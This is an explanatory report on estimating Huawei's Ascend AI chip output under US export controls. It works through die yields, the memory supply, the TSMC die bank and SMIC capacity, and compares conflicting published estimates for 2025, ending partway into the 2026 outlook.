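# Estimates of Huawei Ascend AI chip production under US export controls

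## What is an Ascend chip, and what do the export controls restrict?

Ascend is a line of processors that the Chinese technology company Huawei designs for training and running AI. It is China's main domestically designed alternative to the AI chips of Nvidia, the American company that leads the world market. Since 2019 the United States has used export controls, which are rules on what firms may sell abroad and to whom, to block Huawei's access to foreign chip factories, tools and memory. Nobody outside the supply chain knows how many Ascend chips Huawei makes. For 2025, the US Commerce Department put the number at no more than 200,000, while SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm, estimated 805,000.

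### From wafer to finished chip

People use the word "chip" for both a bare piece of silicon and a complete packaged device, as Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the computing power behind AI, noted in a 2026 report on Huawei. A die is the bare piece of processor silicon, and a finished chip is the working product, with one or more dies and memory in a single package.

HiSilicon, a Huawei subsidiary, designs Ascend chips. A foundry, a company that manufactures chips for other firms, then prints the circuits onto a wafer, a silicon disc 300 millimetres across, which is then cut into dies. Huawei has relied on two foundries: TSMC in Taiwan, the world leader, and SMIC, the most advanced in China. Both have made Ascend dies on 7nm-class processes. The term "7nm" refers to a generation of manufacturing technology, based on transistor density, and doesn't correspond to any length on the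 chip.

The Ascend 910B has a large die, measuring about 666 square millimetres. Gregory Allen estimates that roughly 80 dies fit on a wafer in *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, a March 2025 report from the Washington think tank CSIS. That is fewer than the 106 given by dividing the wafer's area by the die's area, because rectangular dies leave unused space around the edge of a round wafer.

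Many of those 80 dies won't work. The share that does is called the die yield, and it falls steeply as dies get bigger, because defects land on the wafer at random and a bigger die is more likely to contain one. If there are on average D defects per square millimetre, a die of area A has no defects with probability e^(−D×A). In an illustration from Epoch AI, if 70% of 137-square-millimetre phone processors work, only 12% of 800-square-millimetre dies would work at the same defect density.

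Designers can switch off the damaged parts of a die and sell it as a slower model, so one analyst may count a die as working when another counts it as scrap. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, found that the 910B runs with 20 to 25 active cores, against 30 to 32 in the original Ascend 910 of 2019. It gives two possible explanations, that SMIC's manufacturing process damaged the other cores or that Huawei designed the die with fewer. CSIS counts only dies whose performance is not reduced by defects, on the grounds that Huawei's customers show little interest in degraded versions.

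A fast processor also needs data delivered quickly, or it sits idle. AI chips therefore carry high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is made of stacked layers of memory silicon and counted in stacks. SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States dominate the world market, according to CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration’s Updated Export Controls* (December 2024). Samsung was Huawei's most important supplier at the time. CXMT and the smaller XMC make HBM in China, but Epoch AI describes both as only beginning to raise their output in 2026.

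In the last step, packaging, a plant sets the dies and memory stacks side by side on an interposer, a slab of silicon with dense copper wiring that carries data between them through thousands of very short connections. This is the only step where China starts out strong, because foreign chip companies have sent packaging work to firms such as JCET, Tongfu and Huatian for decades. The share of packages that work is called the packaging yield, which is separate from the die yield. Industry sources told CSIS that about 75% of Ascend 910Cs were surviving packaging in early 2025, and Epoch AI assumes 80% in its model. A packaging failure wastes more than a bad die does, because it can ruin good dies and good memory.

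### The 910B and the 910C

Huawei's main AI chips of 2023–2025, the 910B and 910C, use the same kind of die. The 910B has one die, which most versions surround with four 16-gigabyte stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), for 64 gigabytes in all. CSET found one version, the 910B4, that has only two stacks. The 910C puts two 910B dies in a single package. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025), a technical paper on a Huawei computing system, reports that the two dies share eight memory stacks. At 16 gigabytes each, the stacks hold 128 gigabytes.

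| Chip | Processor dies | HBM stacks | Memory | Chips from a million dies, before losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 910B, most versions | 1 | 4 | 64 GB | 1,000,000 |
| 910B4 | 1 | 2 | 32 GB | 1,000,000 |
| 910C | 2 | 8 | 128 GB | 500,000 |

The last column matters when converting dies to chips. A million dies are enough for a million 910Bs but only half a million 910Cs, because each 910C contains two. If Huawei shifts production from 910Bs to 910Cs, its chip count can fall sharply even though the number of working dies hasn't changed.

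Inconsistent product names add to the confusion between chips and dies. The CloudMatrix384 paper calls its two-die processor the "Ascend 910", which was also the name of the 2019 chip. *Huawei Cloud Model-as-a-Service on the CloudMatrix384 SuperPod* (2025), about the same system, calls the processor the 910C. The system holds 384 finished chips, or 768 dies. Nvidia has confused its customers in the same way. Epoch AI notes that the company announced a rack-sized system in 2025 as the NVL144, counting dies, and renamed it the NVL72 in 2026, counting packages.

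### The production rule

Every estimate of Ascend output rests on one piece of arithmetic, whether or not the estimator writes it down:

**Finished chips = the smaller of (dies ÷ dies per package) and (HBM stacks ÷ stacks per package) × packaging yield**

In a hypothetical example, Huawei has a million working dies and 5 million HBM stacks for building 910Cs, and its packaging yield is 75%. The dies are enough for 500,000 packages and the memory for 625,000. The dies run out first, leaving a million HBM stacks unused. Of the 500,000 packages assembled, 375,000 work.

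If the memory supply is instead 3 million stacks, it is enough for only 375,000 packages, of which about 281,000 work. Memory now limits production, and 250,000 good dies go unused. Every eight extra stacks would allow Huawei to assemble another package.

A standard 910B needs four memory stacks for its one die, and a 910C needs eight for its two, so both use four stacks per die. Dies therefore limit production if Huawei has more than four stacks for every working die, and memory limits it if Huawei has fewer. The choice between the two products changes the number of finished chips but not which part is scarce.

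An estimate that starts from wafers also has to include the number of dies per wafer and the share that work. If a foundry processes 10,000 wafers with 80 dies on each, and a quarter of the dies work, it has 200,000 working dies. At two dies per package, that is enough for 100,000 packages, and if 75% of those work, the result is 75,000 finished 910Cs. Each factor is uncertain, and the errors multiply. Doubling the die yield, for example, doubles the estimate, provided there is enough memory for the additional chips.

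The rule gives an upper limit on production, because Huawei also wants SMIC's 7nm-class capacity for phone and server processors, and other Chinese designers compete for the same memory. Packaging capacity could also run short before dies or memory stacks do. Spare dies from one year add to the next year's supply, so a count of only new parts will miss them.

The quantities per package also vary by product. According to Epoch AI, packages in the 2026 Ascend 950 series have two smaller dies of about 400 square millimetres each. The 950DT has four HBM stacks. The 950PR probably uses slower memory instead of HBM, in which case HBM supply doesn't limit its production.

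### Capacity, production, shipments and plans

Published figures often measure different things under similar names. Capacity is what a factory could process, normally given as wafer starts per month, the number of wafers it begins each month. Production is the number of finished chips made over some period. Shipments are the chips sent to customers, which can run above or below production as inventory falls or rises. Planned output is what a company intends or hopes to make. A newspaper report that Huawei "expects to ship" a certain number next year describes planned output, so it is weak evidence for a production estimate even when the two numbers agree.

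These quantities also differ in timing. Manufacturers repeatedly print, etch and coat a wafer before cutting it up, then test and package the chips. Epoch AI assumes five months from wafer start to finished chip when it converts the capacity of Chinese memory plants into Ascend output.

The delay makes a large difference when a factory is expanding. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a plant started 10,000 wafers per month last year and climbs steadily to 30,000 per month by this December. Multiplying the December rate by twelve gives 360,000 wafers, but the plant actually starts about 240,000 this year. With a five-month lag, the chips finished this year come from the roughly 161,000 wafers started between last August and this July, less than half of 360,000. Epoch AI treats a published forecast of memory capacity as a year-end rate and then applies the lag. Together, these two adjustments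 cut its estimate of Huawei's 2026 output from Chinese-made HBM by a factor of four.

### What the export controls restrict

US controls have reached the inputs one at a time, and the order explains a good deal about where Huawei's parts came from.

The first step took effect on 16 May 2019, when the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that runs export controls, added Huawei and 68 of its affiliates, including HiSilicon, to its Entity List (*Addition of Entities to the Entity List*, 2019). Sellers now needed a licence to supply them with goods, software or technology subject to US export rules, and officials would refuse applications by default. This reduced Huawei's American supplies, but TSMC could still make Huawei's dies in Taiwan, and the first Ascend 910, which TSMC made, went on sale that year.

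The US Bureau of Industry and Security next restricted Huawei's supply of dies, extending its controls to foreign factories on 15 May 2020. Foreign companies using US equipment or technology would need a licence before selling chip components to Huawei or HiSilicon (Liza Mark, *BIS's Expansion of Foreign Direct Product Rule Targeting Huawei*, 2020). The rule applied to TSMC because it depends on American equipment. On 17 August, the Bureau's *Addition of Huawei Non-U.S. Affiliates to the Entity List* (2020) expanded the rule to cover deals in which Huawei took any part, as buyer, middleman or end user. According to the legal publisher JD Supra, this extended the controls to off-the-shelf products that Huawei had not designed.

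Huawei lost access to its foundry, TSMC, and CSET estimates that it needed at least two years to redesign the chip and move production to SMIC. Huawei also obtained a large stock of dies from TSMC through intermediaries.

The rules of 7 October 2022 covered all of China and had two parts. One restricted sales of advanced AI chips, such as Nvidia's. This restriction doesn't cut off any component Huawei needs for Ascend chips, and if anything it gives Chinese buyers a reason to want them. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, versions of its chips with slower chip-to-chip connections to stay within the limits. In October 2023 the Bureau changed the thresholds to block those too.

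The other branch restricted the equipment used to make advanced chips, and a companion rule in October 2023 added tools to the list. In his Senate subcommittee testimony, *China’s Challenge to American AI Leadership*, Allen (2025) called the equipment controls the most important that the United States has. They affect two factors in chip production, the number of wafers SMIC can process and the share of dies that work.

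The best-known tool SMIC lacks is the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machine, which prints the finest patterns. SMIC ordered one in April 2018, but export controls blocked the delivery even before the 2022 rules. It uses older deep-ultraviolet machines instead and prints a layer in several passes, a slower method called multipatterning. But industry sources told CSIS that SMIC's 7nm-class expansion was held back by a shortage of American tools for etching, deposition, inspection and measurement, not by lithography. A factory without enough inspection tools struggles to find the faults that lower its die yield. The weak point of the controls was that many of these tools can also make older kinds of chip, so suppliers could keep selling them to Chinese factories that said they would make nothing more advanced.

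Exports of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to China stayed largely unrestricted until the end of 2024. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) took effect on 2 December, and sellers had until 31 December to comply with its HBM provisions. The rule sets a threshold of 3.3 gigabytes per second per square millimetre for a stack's bandwidth divided by its area. In practice, CSIS reports, this blocks exports to China of HBM2e and everything newer, but still allows exports of the older HBM2 to buyers who will not put it into AI chips. The Ascend 910B uses HBM2e. The rule applies to Samsung and SK Hynix as well as Micron, because the Korean firms manufacture with American tools. It also restricts equipment that CXMT and XMC would need to make advanced HBM themselves.

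Some of Huawei's HBM purchases before December 2024 may not have been lawful. CSIS describes the preceding months as a chance to stock up legally, but its sources thought some of the buying may have gone through shell companies. The August 2020 rule, as worded, already seems to have required a licence for foreign-made memory that a supplier knowingly sold to Huawei. The December 2024 rule clearly extended the restrictions to all of China, so another Chinese firm could no longer freely buy advanced HBM and pass it on. News of the plan leaked in August 2024, and Huawei used the four months before the rule to build a stockpile.

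The Commerce Department's Foundry Rule of 15 January 2025 introduced a white-list system for making advanced chips for outside designers. CSIS expected the rule to stop Huawei's shell companies from having chips made at TSMC.

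## How many processor dies could Huawei get from TSMC and SMIC?

Since 2020 Huawei has had two sources of Ascend dies. It bought a fixed stock from TSMC through intermediaries and has been using it up. SMIC can deliver new dies every month, and the number depends on how many wafers SMIC allocates to Ascend and how many dies on each wafer work.

### The TSMC die bank

US rules barred TSMC from making Huawei's chips after 2020, but a foundry makes chips from the designs its customers submit, and a customer may be ordering for someone else. According to Epoch AI, Huawei bought roughly $500 million of TSMC's 7nm wafers in 2024 through a shell company, Sophgo. CSIS refers to shell companies in the plural, so Sophgo may not have been the only one. An unnamed Taiwanese official admitted to the New York Times that the chips had reached Huawei.

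Physical evidence came from teardowns, in which engineers open a finished chip and examine the silicon inside. Epoch AI cites one that found TSMC dies in the Ascend 910C. A teardown can show who made the dies in the chips examined, but not how many more dies Huawei has in storage. To estimate the size of this stock, called the die bank, analysts have had to rely on people with inside knowledge.

Government officials told CSIS that TSMC had made more than 2 million 910B dies and that Huawei had all of them by March 2025. Six months later, *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, a SemiAnalysis study by Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025), put the number at more than 2.9 million. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, a December 2025 article by Chris McGuire for the Council on Foreign Relations, also gives nearly 3 million, made in 2023 and 2024. These figures conflict less than they seem to, because the officials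 gave CSIS a minimum. Counting every die on the delivered wafers would also give a higher number than counting only the working ones.

CSIS calculates that 2 million dies are enough for 1 million 910Cs, of which about 750,000 would work if 75% survive packaging. By the same calculation, 2.9 million dies would yield 1.45 million packages and about 1.09 million working chips. The two results differ by about 340,000 working 910Cs, which is more than the Commerce Department's figure for all of 2025. Both also assume that Huawei had enough memory and used none of the dies in 910Bs.

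### How the controls leaked

In the CSIS report, Allen argues that Washington's worst option is to regulate aggressively while leaving large loopholes and enforcing weakly. This has nearly all the drawbacks of strict controls without the strategic benefit, and he thinks it describes much of what the last two administrations did. His examples include the die bank and the months of warning before the memory rule. He also notes that the Bureau of Industry and Security had fewer than 600 employees and a budget just under $200 million to police all US exports with both civilian and military uses.

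His most consequential example concerns factory tools. Two Chinese chipmakers, SiEn and Pensun, bought American etching, deposition and inspection equipment after telling the suppliers they would make only chips less advanced than 14nm. They also denied any link to Huawei. Neither had enough customers to keep its machines busy, and some machines never ran. CSIS's sources said the two firms agreed in late 2024 to sell equipment to SMIC, that a Huawei factory in Dongguan also gave up tools, and that all the equipment SMIC wanted had reached its SN2 plant in Shanghai by early 2025.

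Patel and colleagues write that when the United States announces new equipment controls, Japan and the Netherlands often follow six months later or not at all, and Chinese firms use the delay to order years' worth of machines.

The tools probably matter more than the dies in the long run, because they add to SMIC's output every month, while Huawei can use each TSMC die only once. CSIS's sources said SMIC expected the transferred equipment to help raise its 7nm capacity from about 20,000 wafers a month to 50,000. At CSIS's figures of 80 dies per wafer and a 20% die yield, the extra 30,000 wafers would produce 480,000 working Ascend dies a month. If SMIC gave all the new capacity to Ascend, it could replace a stockpile of 2 million dies in a little over four months. If it gave a quarter, it would need about 17 months.

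The main regulatory consequence for TSMC was a duty to investigate its customers. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule* ties the January 2025 foundry rule directly to the diversion of dies to Huawei. That rule, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), required foundries to presume that any logic chip made on a 16nm-class or newer process was a restricted AI chip.

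*美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다* (Lee Hyung-doo, 2026), an article in South Korea's Electronic Times, describes three ways around the presumption. The US government could approve the designer, the foundry could verify the chip itself, or a government-approved packaging company could confirm that the finished chip had fewer than a set number of transistors, normally 30 billion. Smaller designers without approval relied on the last two. A Chinese firm could exploit them by setting up a front company in Southeast Asia and splitting an AI processor into chips that each stayed below the limit.

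A new US rule closed both of those routes to such firms on 19 November 2026, the date given in Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). It applies to designers that are located, or whose parent company is headquartered, in China, Russia and other listed countries, as well as Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil. The new rule tightened the January 2025 rule, which had never lapsed; Miller Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year Review and 2026 Mid Year Update* lists it as still in effect in mid-2026. McGuire's *After Jensen Huang’s Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* instead describes the change as reimposing Biden-era restrictions that officials had not fully enforced.

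TSMC reacted within days. The Straits Times' *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs* (2026), citing unnamed sources, reports that the company will halt some Chinese orders on 16nm and smaller processes unless the customer gets a US licence. Most Chinese designers would have to use 28nm and 40nm processes instead.

None of this recovers the dies Huawei already has. Huawei's remaining route to TSMC dies is through approved designers, and CSIS warned in 2025 that one of them might be tempted by the money to pass TSMC's chips on to Huawei.

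### SMIC's process and capacity

SMIC has made 7nm-class chips at SN2 since July 2021. This became widely known in August 2023, when Huawei released the Mate 60 Pro, a 5G phone whose processor SMIC had made without extreme ultraviolet machines. The phone was weaker evidence about Ascend, because its processor has only about a fifth of the area of a 910B die.

SMIC calls that process N+2, and it has since brought a denser one, N+3, into mass production. Analysts disagree about what to call N+3. Epoch AI labels it 7nm in one passage and groups it with "5–7 nm equivalent" processes in another, while McGuire wrote in late 2025 that SMIC was stuck at 7nm. Its density is a better guide than either label. N+3 fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, about half the 224 million of the TSMC process that Nvidia uses for its Rubin chips. Finer patterns need more multipatterning, and each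 extra pass can introduce defects. SMIC's process for the 910 generation is N+2, but it makes the Ascend 950 on N+3, so a die yield from N+2 may be too high for the 950.

Patel and colleagues estimate SMIC's capacity for 7nm and below at 45,000 wafer starts a month by the end of 2025, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. They call this conservative, and it leaves out the factories Huawei is building for itself. Their 2025 figure is close to the 50,000 that CSIS reported, but the CSIS figure was SMIC's own target, so the similarity doesn't confirm that SMIC reached that capacity.

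They are also year-end rates. If SMIC climbed steadily from 20,000 wafers a month at the start of 2025 to 45,000 in December, it started about 390,000 wafers that year.

Patel and colleagues write that SMIC gave Ascend a relatively low share of this capacity in 2025, because small phone processors yield better and make more business sense. They expected the share to be easy to raise. TSMC was making phone processors for Oppo and Xiaomi, so SMIC didn't have to, and they believed TSMC was also making Huawei's server processors and network switches for shell companies. If the November 2026 rule cuts off such orders, some of the designers will presumably turn to SMIC and compete with Ascend for wafers.

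Further growth in die production depends on access to chipmaking tools. SMIC makes its 7nm-class chips with immersion lithography machines from ASML, the Dutch market leader. McGuire expected Congress to pass the MATCH Act by the end of 2026, and the act would ban exports of all ASML immersion machines to China.

Patel and colleagues say in their SemiAnalysis study that SMIC needs at most 20,000 wafers a month to produce "millions of Ascend die per month", which can't be right as written. At 80 dies per wafer, 20,000 wafers hold 1.6 million dies, and at a 20% yield only 320,000 of those work. That is 3.8 million working dies a year, so the claim holds if "per month" should read "per year".

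### How many dies work

A source told CSIS that about 16 of the 80 Ascend dies on an SMIC wafer are fully functional, which is the 20% yield used above. The Financial Times had reported on 24 February 2025, citing two anonymous people, that the yield was up to about 40%. CSIS's industry sources rejected this figure, and CSIS suggests that the newspaper's sources may have counted dies that work at reduced performance. Using a 40% yield instead of 20% would double any estimate of SMIC's output.

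Phone processors offer a rough check on it, because the die-yield formula, e^(−D×A), applies to both small and large dies. The 70% phone-die yield in Epoch AI's illustration implies 0.26 defects per square centimetre. At that defect density, about 18% of 666-square-millimetre 910B dies and 35% of 400-square-millimetre Ascend 950 dies would work. The table repeats the calculation for a worse process and a better one.

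| Phone die, 137 mm² | Defects per cm² | Ascend 950 die, 400 mm² | Ascend 910B die, 666 mm² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.51 | 13% | 3% |
| 70% | 0.26 | 35% | 18% |
| 83% | 0.14 | 58% | 40% |

CSIS puts SMIC's yield on phone processors between 50% and 70%. The top of that range fits a 910B yield of about 20%. A 910B yield of 40% would require a phone yield of about 83%, well above that range. This favours CSIS's figure for fully functional dies in early 2025, but only weakly, because the phone yields also come from industry sources. The formula also leaves out dies that Huawei could sell with damaged cores switched off, and including those dies would fit CSIS's explanation of the 40%.

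Yields have probably risen since. CSIS expected SMIC's yield to rise well above 20% as it installed inspection tools and its engineers learned from higher production volumes. For comparison, Nvidia's large processors had a defect-free yield of about 41.5% when Nvidia moved them to TSMC's 7nm process in 2020.

Huawei has also increased the number of working dies per wafer by shrinking the die. The number of dies of area A that fit on a round wafer of diameter d is approximately πd²/4A − πd/√(2A). This gives 80 for the 910B, matching CSIS's count, and about 143 for a 400-square-millimetre die. At Epoch AI's illustrative defect density, a wafer then holds about 14 working 910B dies or 50 working 950 dies. Both the 910C and the 950 use two dies per package, so a wafer is enough for 7 packages of the 910C or 25 of the 950. Each 950 contains 40% less processor silicon than a 910C, but the wafer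 still supplies about twice as much working silicon. The gain is smaller if N+3 has more defects than N+2.

### Did SMIC make the 910 series?

McGuire suggests that TSMC may have made the vast majority of 910B and 910C dies, or even all of them, because Huawei's roadmap for 2026 showed new chips with less processing power than the 910C. Huawei would probably not release weaker chips if it had a good domestic supply of large dies, so perhaps it never had one. Epoch AI similarly interprets the new chips' smaller dies as a concession to SMIC's yields.

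The die bank was large enough for McGuire to be nearly right. If nearly all of the 2024 chips were 910Bs, the Ascend chips that Patel and colleagues count for 2024 and 2025 contain about 2 million dies. At a 75% packaging yield, Huawei would have used about 2.6 million dies to make them, and a bank of 2.9 million could have covered them all.

The claim that SMIC made none of the dies is harder to defend. CSIS's source gave a yield for 910B dies at SMIC, which implies that SMIC has made some. Epoch AI also estimates that Huawei will build about 430,000 more 910Cs in 2026, which would take over a million dies at the 80% packaging yield Epoch assumes. After two years of use, even the larger estimated die bank would not have that many left. If both sets of estimates are roughly correct, SMIC must have supplied some of the difference.

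Patel and colleagues expected SMIC to contribute far more than that, making 1 million 910Cs and almost half a million 910Bs in 2025, though limited memory supply would prevent Huawei from finishing them all. If these figures count chips, they amount to nearly 2.5 million dies. At a 20% yield, SMIC would have needed about 13,000 wafers a month, or 40% of its average capacity for the year, which is hard to reconcile with a "relatively low" share for Ascend. McGuire gives SemiAnalysis's estimate as up to 1.5 million dies, which matches the sum of the two figures if they count dies instead. That would take 7,800 wafers a month, which is more plausible.

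Most likely, TSMC made the dies for most of the 910-series chips Huawei finished by the end of 2025, while SMIC made a smaller but growing number. This is consistent with SMIC expanding quickly, because capacity installed during 2025 would mostly yield finished chips in 2026.

By then Huawei needed SMIC more, because the 950 uses a different die and the old stock can't be used in it. SMIC looks able to meet the demand. Epoch AI's estimate for 2026 includes about 1.07 million 950-series chips, which would take about 2.7 million dies after allowing for packaging losses. At a 35% die yield, SMIC could make them with about 4,400 wafers a month, or 8% of the average capacity that Patel and colleagues forecast for the year. Even at a 13% yield, the table's pessimistic case, it would need about 12,000 wafers a month, less than a quarter of that capacity.

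## How many Ascend chips were made in 2025, and did memory set the limit?

Published estimates of Huawei's 2025 output range from 200,000 to 1 million chips. A shortage of dies can't explain the low estimates, because TSMC alone had supplied nearly 3 million dies. The estimates differ because of what each estimator counted and how much memory each thought Huawei had.

### The estimates and who made them

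The lowest estimate comes from the US government. On 12 June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce under secretary in charge of export controls, told a House subcommittee that Huawei's capacity to make Ascend chips that year would be "at or below 200,000", as quoted in *Huawei's Advanced AI Chip Capacity Assessed at Only 200,000/Year*. Bloomberg Law's *US Says Export Controls to Keep Huawei AI Output Limited in 2025* (2025) reports that he was answering lawmakers who worried that China was gaining ground, and that he also warned them against complacency. The Commerce Department published no method for the estimate.

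Newspapers relied on unnamed people who knew Huawei's plans. The Financial Times reported a plan for 100,000 910Cs and 300,000 910Bs, according to TechPowerUp. Two months later, the Wall Street Journal put expected deliveries of the two models at more than 800,000, according to TrendForce (2025). In September, Bloomberg reported figures of about 300,000 910Cs and up to 1 million dies, in a story Gulf News ran as *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China*.

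Most analysts gave higher figures. The brokerage Mizuho Securities forecast 700,000 chips, according to TechNode's *Huawei to ship 700000 Ascend AI chips in 2025 despite yield challenges* (2025). Patel and colleagues at SemiAnalysis counted 805,000, and Epoch AI estimates 800,000. Nvidia put the figure at 1 million in a report to the US government, which The Wire China reviewed. After the year ended, the market research firm IDC counted about 812,000 Huawei chips shipped, according to The Decoder's *Chinese chipmakers now control 41 percent of China's AI accelerator market*.

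| Estimator | Date | Figure for 2025 | Evidence | Interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial Times, via TechPowerUp | Feb 2025 | 400,000 finished chips, planned | Unnamed insiders | Insiders' motives unknown |
| Wall Street Journal, via TrendForce | Apr 2025 | Over 800,000 910Bs and 910Cs, expected deliveries | Unnamed sources | Sources' motives unknown |
| Mizuho, via TechNode | May 2025 | 700,000 chips shipped | Broker's forecast | Serves investors |
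| Commerce Department | 12 June 2025 | Capacity of at most 200,000 chips | None published | Enforces the controls |
| Patel and colleagues | Sept 2025 | 805,000 chips, 653,000 of them 910Cs | Supply-chain model | Sell research; want tighter memory controls |
| Bloomberg, via Gulf News | Sept 2025 | About 300,000 910Cs; up to 1 million dies | Unnamed people who knew Huawei's plans | Sources' motives unknown |
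| Nvidia, via The Wire China | 2025 | 1 million chips sold | Other analysts' figures | Wanted to sell chips to China |
| Epoch AI | 2026 | 800,000 finished chips | Estimates built partly on SemiAnalysis data | No evident commercial stake |
| IDC, via The Decoder | 2026 | About 812,000 chips shipped | Count after the year ended | Sells market data |

Four of the nine figures lie at or just above 800,000, but they are not all independent, since Epoch AI takes much of its supply data from SemiAnalysis. Nvidia's figure of one million provides even less independent evidence. The Wire China found that Nvidia had done no new modelling and had cited SemiAnalysis, CSIS and Wall Street firms such as Bernstein and Morgan Stanley. Nvidia was also asking for permission to sell to China, and its case was stronger if Huawei looked powerful.

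IDC's count deserves the most weight because most of the others are forecasts. It is part of a survey of the whole Chinese market, which Khaleej Times' *Chinese chipmakers claim nearly half of local market* puts at about 4 million accelerator cards, including 1.65 million from Chinese vendors. The count may still be somewhat high for the 910 series, because some of the chips could have come from 2024 inventory and some may be Huawei's smaller inference cards.

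A narrower count also suggests that 812,000 is too high. DIGITIMES's *Government policies drive China's chip autonomy* forecasts that Chinese vendors will ship 2.123 million high-end cloud accelerators in 2026, up 136%. That implies about 900,000 in 2025, and Huawei would have needed 90% of them to reach 812,000. A total of 700,000 to 800,000 finished chips fits the evidence best, and the true number is more likely to be below that range than above it.

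### Differences in what is counted

Bloomberg's figure of 300,000 chips covers only the 910C, while its figure of 1 million dies covers the whole Ascend line. At two dies each, the 910Cs use 600,000 of those dies. If the other 400,000 went into 910Bs, which use one die each, Huawei would finish up to 700,000 chips in total.

That calculation leaves out packaging losses, but Bloomberg's numbers seem to include them already. Its sources projected 1.6 million dies for 2026, which would go into 600,000 910Cs and 100,000 of a new four-die chip. Those chips would use all 1.6 million dies, leaving none for failed packages. The sources also said the projections included dies in inventory and Huawei's internal yield estimates.

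Bloomberg's and SemiAnalysis's estimates of finished chips differ by only about 13%, but their estimates of the mix of models differ much more. SemiAnalysis counts more than twice as many 910Cs as Bloomberg, and its chips contain about 1.46 million dies against Bloomberg's 1 million, so similar chip totals can imply very different amounts of computing power.

The Commerce figure is harder to reconcile with the other estimates. Kessler's figure was for capacity, which should be at least as high as output. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick gave the same number that month, but The Wire China describes his figure as covering advanced chips from all of China.

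Two readings of Kessler's number would narrow the gap, though both are conjecture. If he meant only 910Cs, his number would match the 200,000 that Bloomberg reported Huawei had told customers it could sell them by the end of the year. Huawei reserved about 100,000 more for its own cloud business and possibly some state projects. If he meant only chips with SMIC dies, SMIC could easily have supplied the wafers. Making 200,000 910Cs would take about 2,800 wafers a month at a 20% die yield and a 75% packaging yield.

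The Commerce figure of 200,000 is almost certainly too low as a total for all Ascend chips made in 2025. To ship 812,000 chips that year while making only 200,000, Huawei would have needed more than 600,000 finished chips in stock on 1 January. Patel and colleagues, who reject the Commerce figure, think Huawei shipped only 507,000 in 2024.

McGuire attributes another low figure, 200,000 to 300,000 finished chips in 2025, to SemiAnalysis, but the firm's September report gives 805,000 for 2025 and 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs for 2026. He may have moved the 2026 forecast to the wrong year or used a different SemiAnalysis publication. He also calls 800,000 double the highest public estimate, so his article probably doesn't draw on the September report. The Wall Street Journal had also reported more than 800,000 in April. The range he attributes to press reports, 300,000 to 400,000, covers Huawei's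 reported plans, and its lower end matches Bloomberg's count of 910Cs alone.

### Did memory limit production in 2025?

Patel and colleagues argue that Huawei had plenty of dies but too little high-bandwidth memory (HBM). They estimate that Samsung sold 11.4 million stacks directly to China, 7 million of them in the month between when the US announced its memory rule in December 2024 and when it began enforcing it. Samsung had memory to sell because it had failed to win Western AI chip companies as customers. Including other suppliers and routes, they estimate a total of 13 million stacks.

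Physical evidence supports claims about where the memory came from, but not about how much there was. The House Select Committee on the CCP (2025), a congressional committee on competition with China, cites a teardown in which the analysis firm TechInsights found Samsung and SK Hynix components in the 910C.

Each 910C package uses eight stacks, so 13 million stacks are enough for about 1.6 million packages. Huawei could finish fewer than that, because other Chinese companies bought some of the memory and some packages fail. Epoch AI allows for both, assumes that 80% of the stacks went to Huawei, and subtracts what Huawei used in late 2024 and 2025.

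| Step in Epoch AI's calculation | HBM stacks |
|---|---|
| Foreign stacks bought before the controls | 13.0 million |
| Huawei's 80% share | 10.4 million |
| Stacks in 300,000 finished 910Bs and 610,000 finished 910Cs | 6.1 million |
| The same, plus stacks lost at an 80% packaging yield | 7.6 million |
| Left at the start of 2026 | 2.8 million |

The remaining 2.8 million stacks are enough for 350,000 910C packages, of which 280,000 would work.

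This remainder is a small difference between two large and uncertain numbers. Huawei could build only 150,000 more 910Cs if it got 70% of the foreign memory instead of 80%, and 410,000 more if it got 90%. The remainder also depends on the number of older chips, and SemiAnalysis counts more 910Bs than Epoch because it includes all of 2024. If SemiAnalysis's chip counts for both years are used in Epoch's calculation, with the 2024 chips treated as 910Bs, there is enough memory left for fewer than 60,000 910Cs.

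These two results suggest different answers to whether memory limited production in 2025. If Huawei ended the year with enough memory for 280,000 more chips, either something else limited production or Huawei was saving memory for later. If it had almost none left, memory was close to being the limit. Patel and colleagues are inconsistent about when memory would become the limit. They write that Huawei would make only 805,000 chips in 2025 but could have made 1.175 million with enough memory. They also write that Huawei could make millions of chips in 2025 and would hit the memory limit in 2026.

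Bloomberg's sources said Huawei had struggled for much of 2025 to ship 910Cs, and they blamed the shortage partly on the difficulty of putting two dies in one package. Output improved over the summer. Huawei couldn't easily have increased output mid-year if it had been running out of memory, so packaging was probably the tighter limit at first. Memory became the limit around the end of the year, or slightly later if Epoch's stock estimate is right.

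Beijing's negotiators seem to have expected memory to limit chip production. According to Patel and colleagues, in the 2025 trade talks they asked Washington to relax its memory controls but didn't ask for lithography tools or more access to TSMC.

Smuggling makes the stock harder to estimate. Patel and colleagues say that two companies, CoAsia Electronics and Faraday, supplied China with non-functional chips attached to HBM that was presumably still usable. They believe this trade stopped after they exposed it in 2025. Epoch AI estimates the trade's size from the companies' monthly revenue filings, treating revenue above the usual level as memory sales at $15 a gigabyte.

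On that basis, smuggled memory replaced enough of the stockpile in 2025 to leave memory for another 150,000 910Cs, raising the 2026 figure from 280,000 to 430,000. Epoch's assumptions imply that this would require about $450 million of smuggled HBM. Epoch calls the estimate speculative, and it would be half as large if the memory had cost $30 a gigabyte.

### What could Huawei make in 2026?

Epoch AI estimates 1.5 million finished chips in 2026, almost double its 2025 figure, from four supplies of memory.

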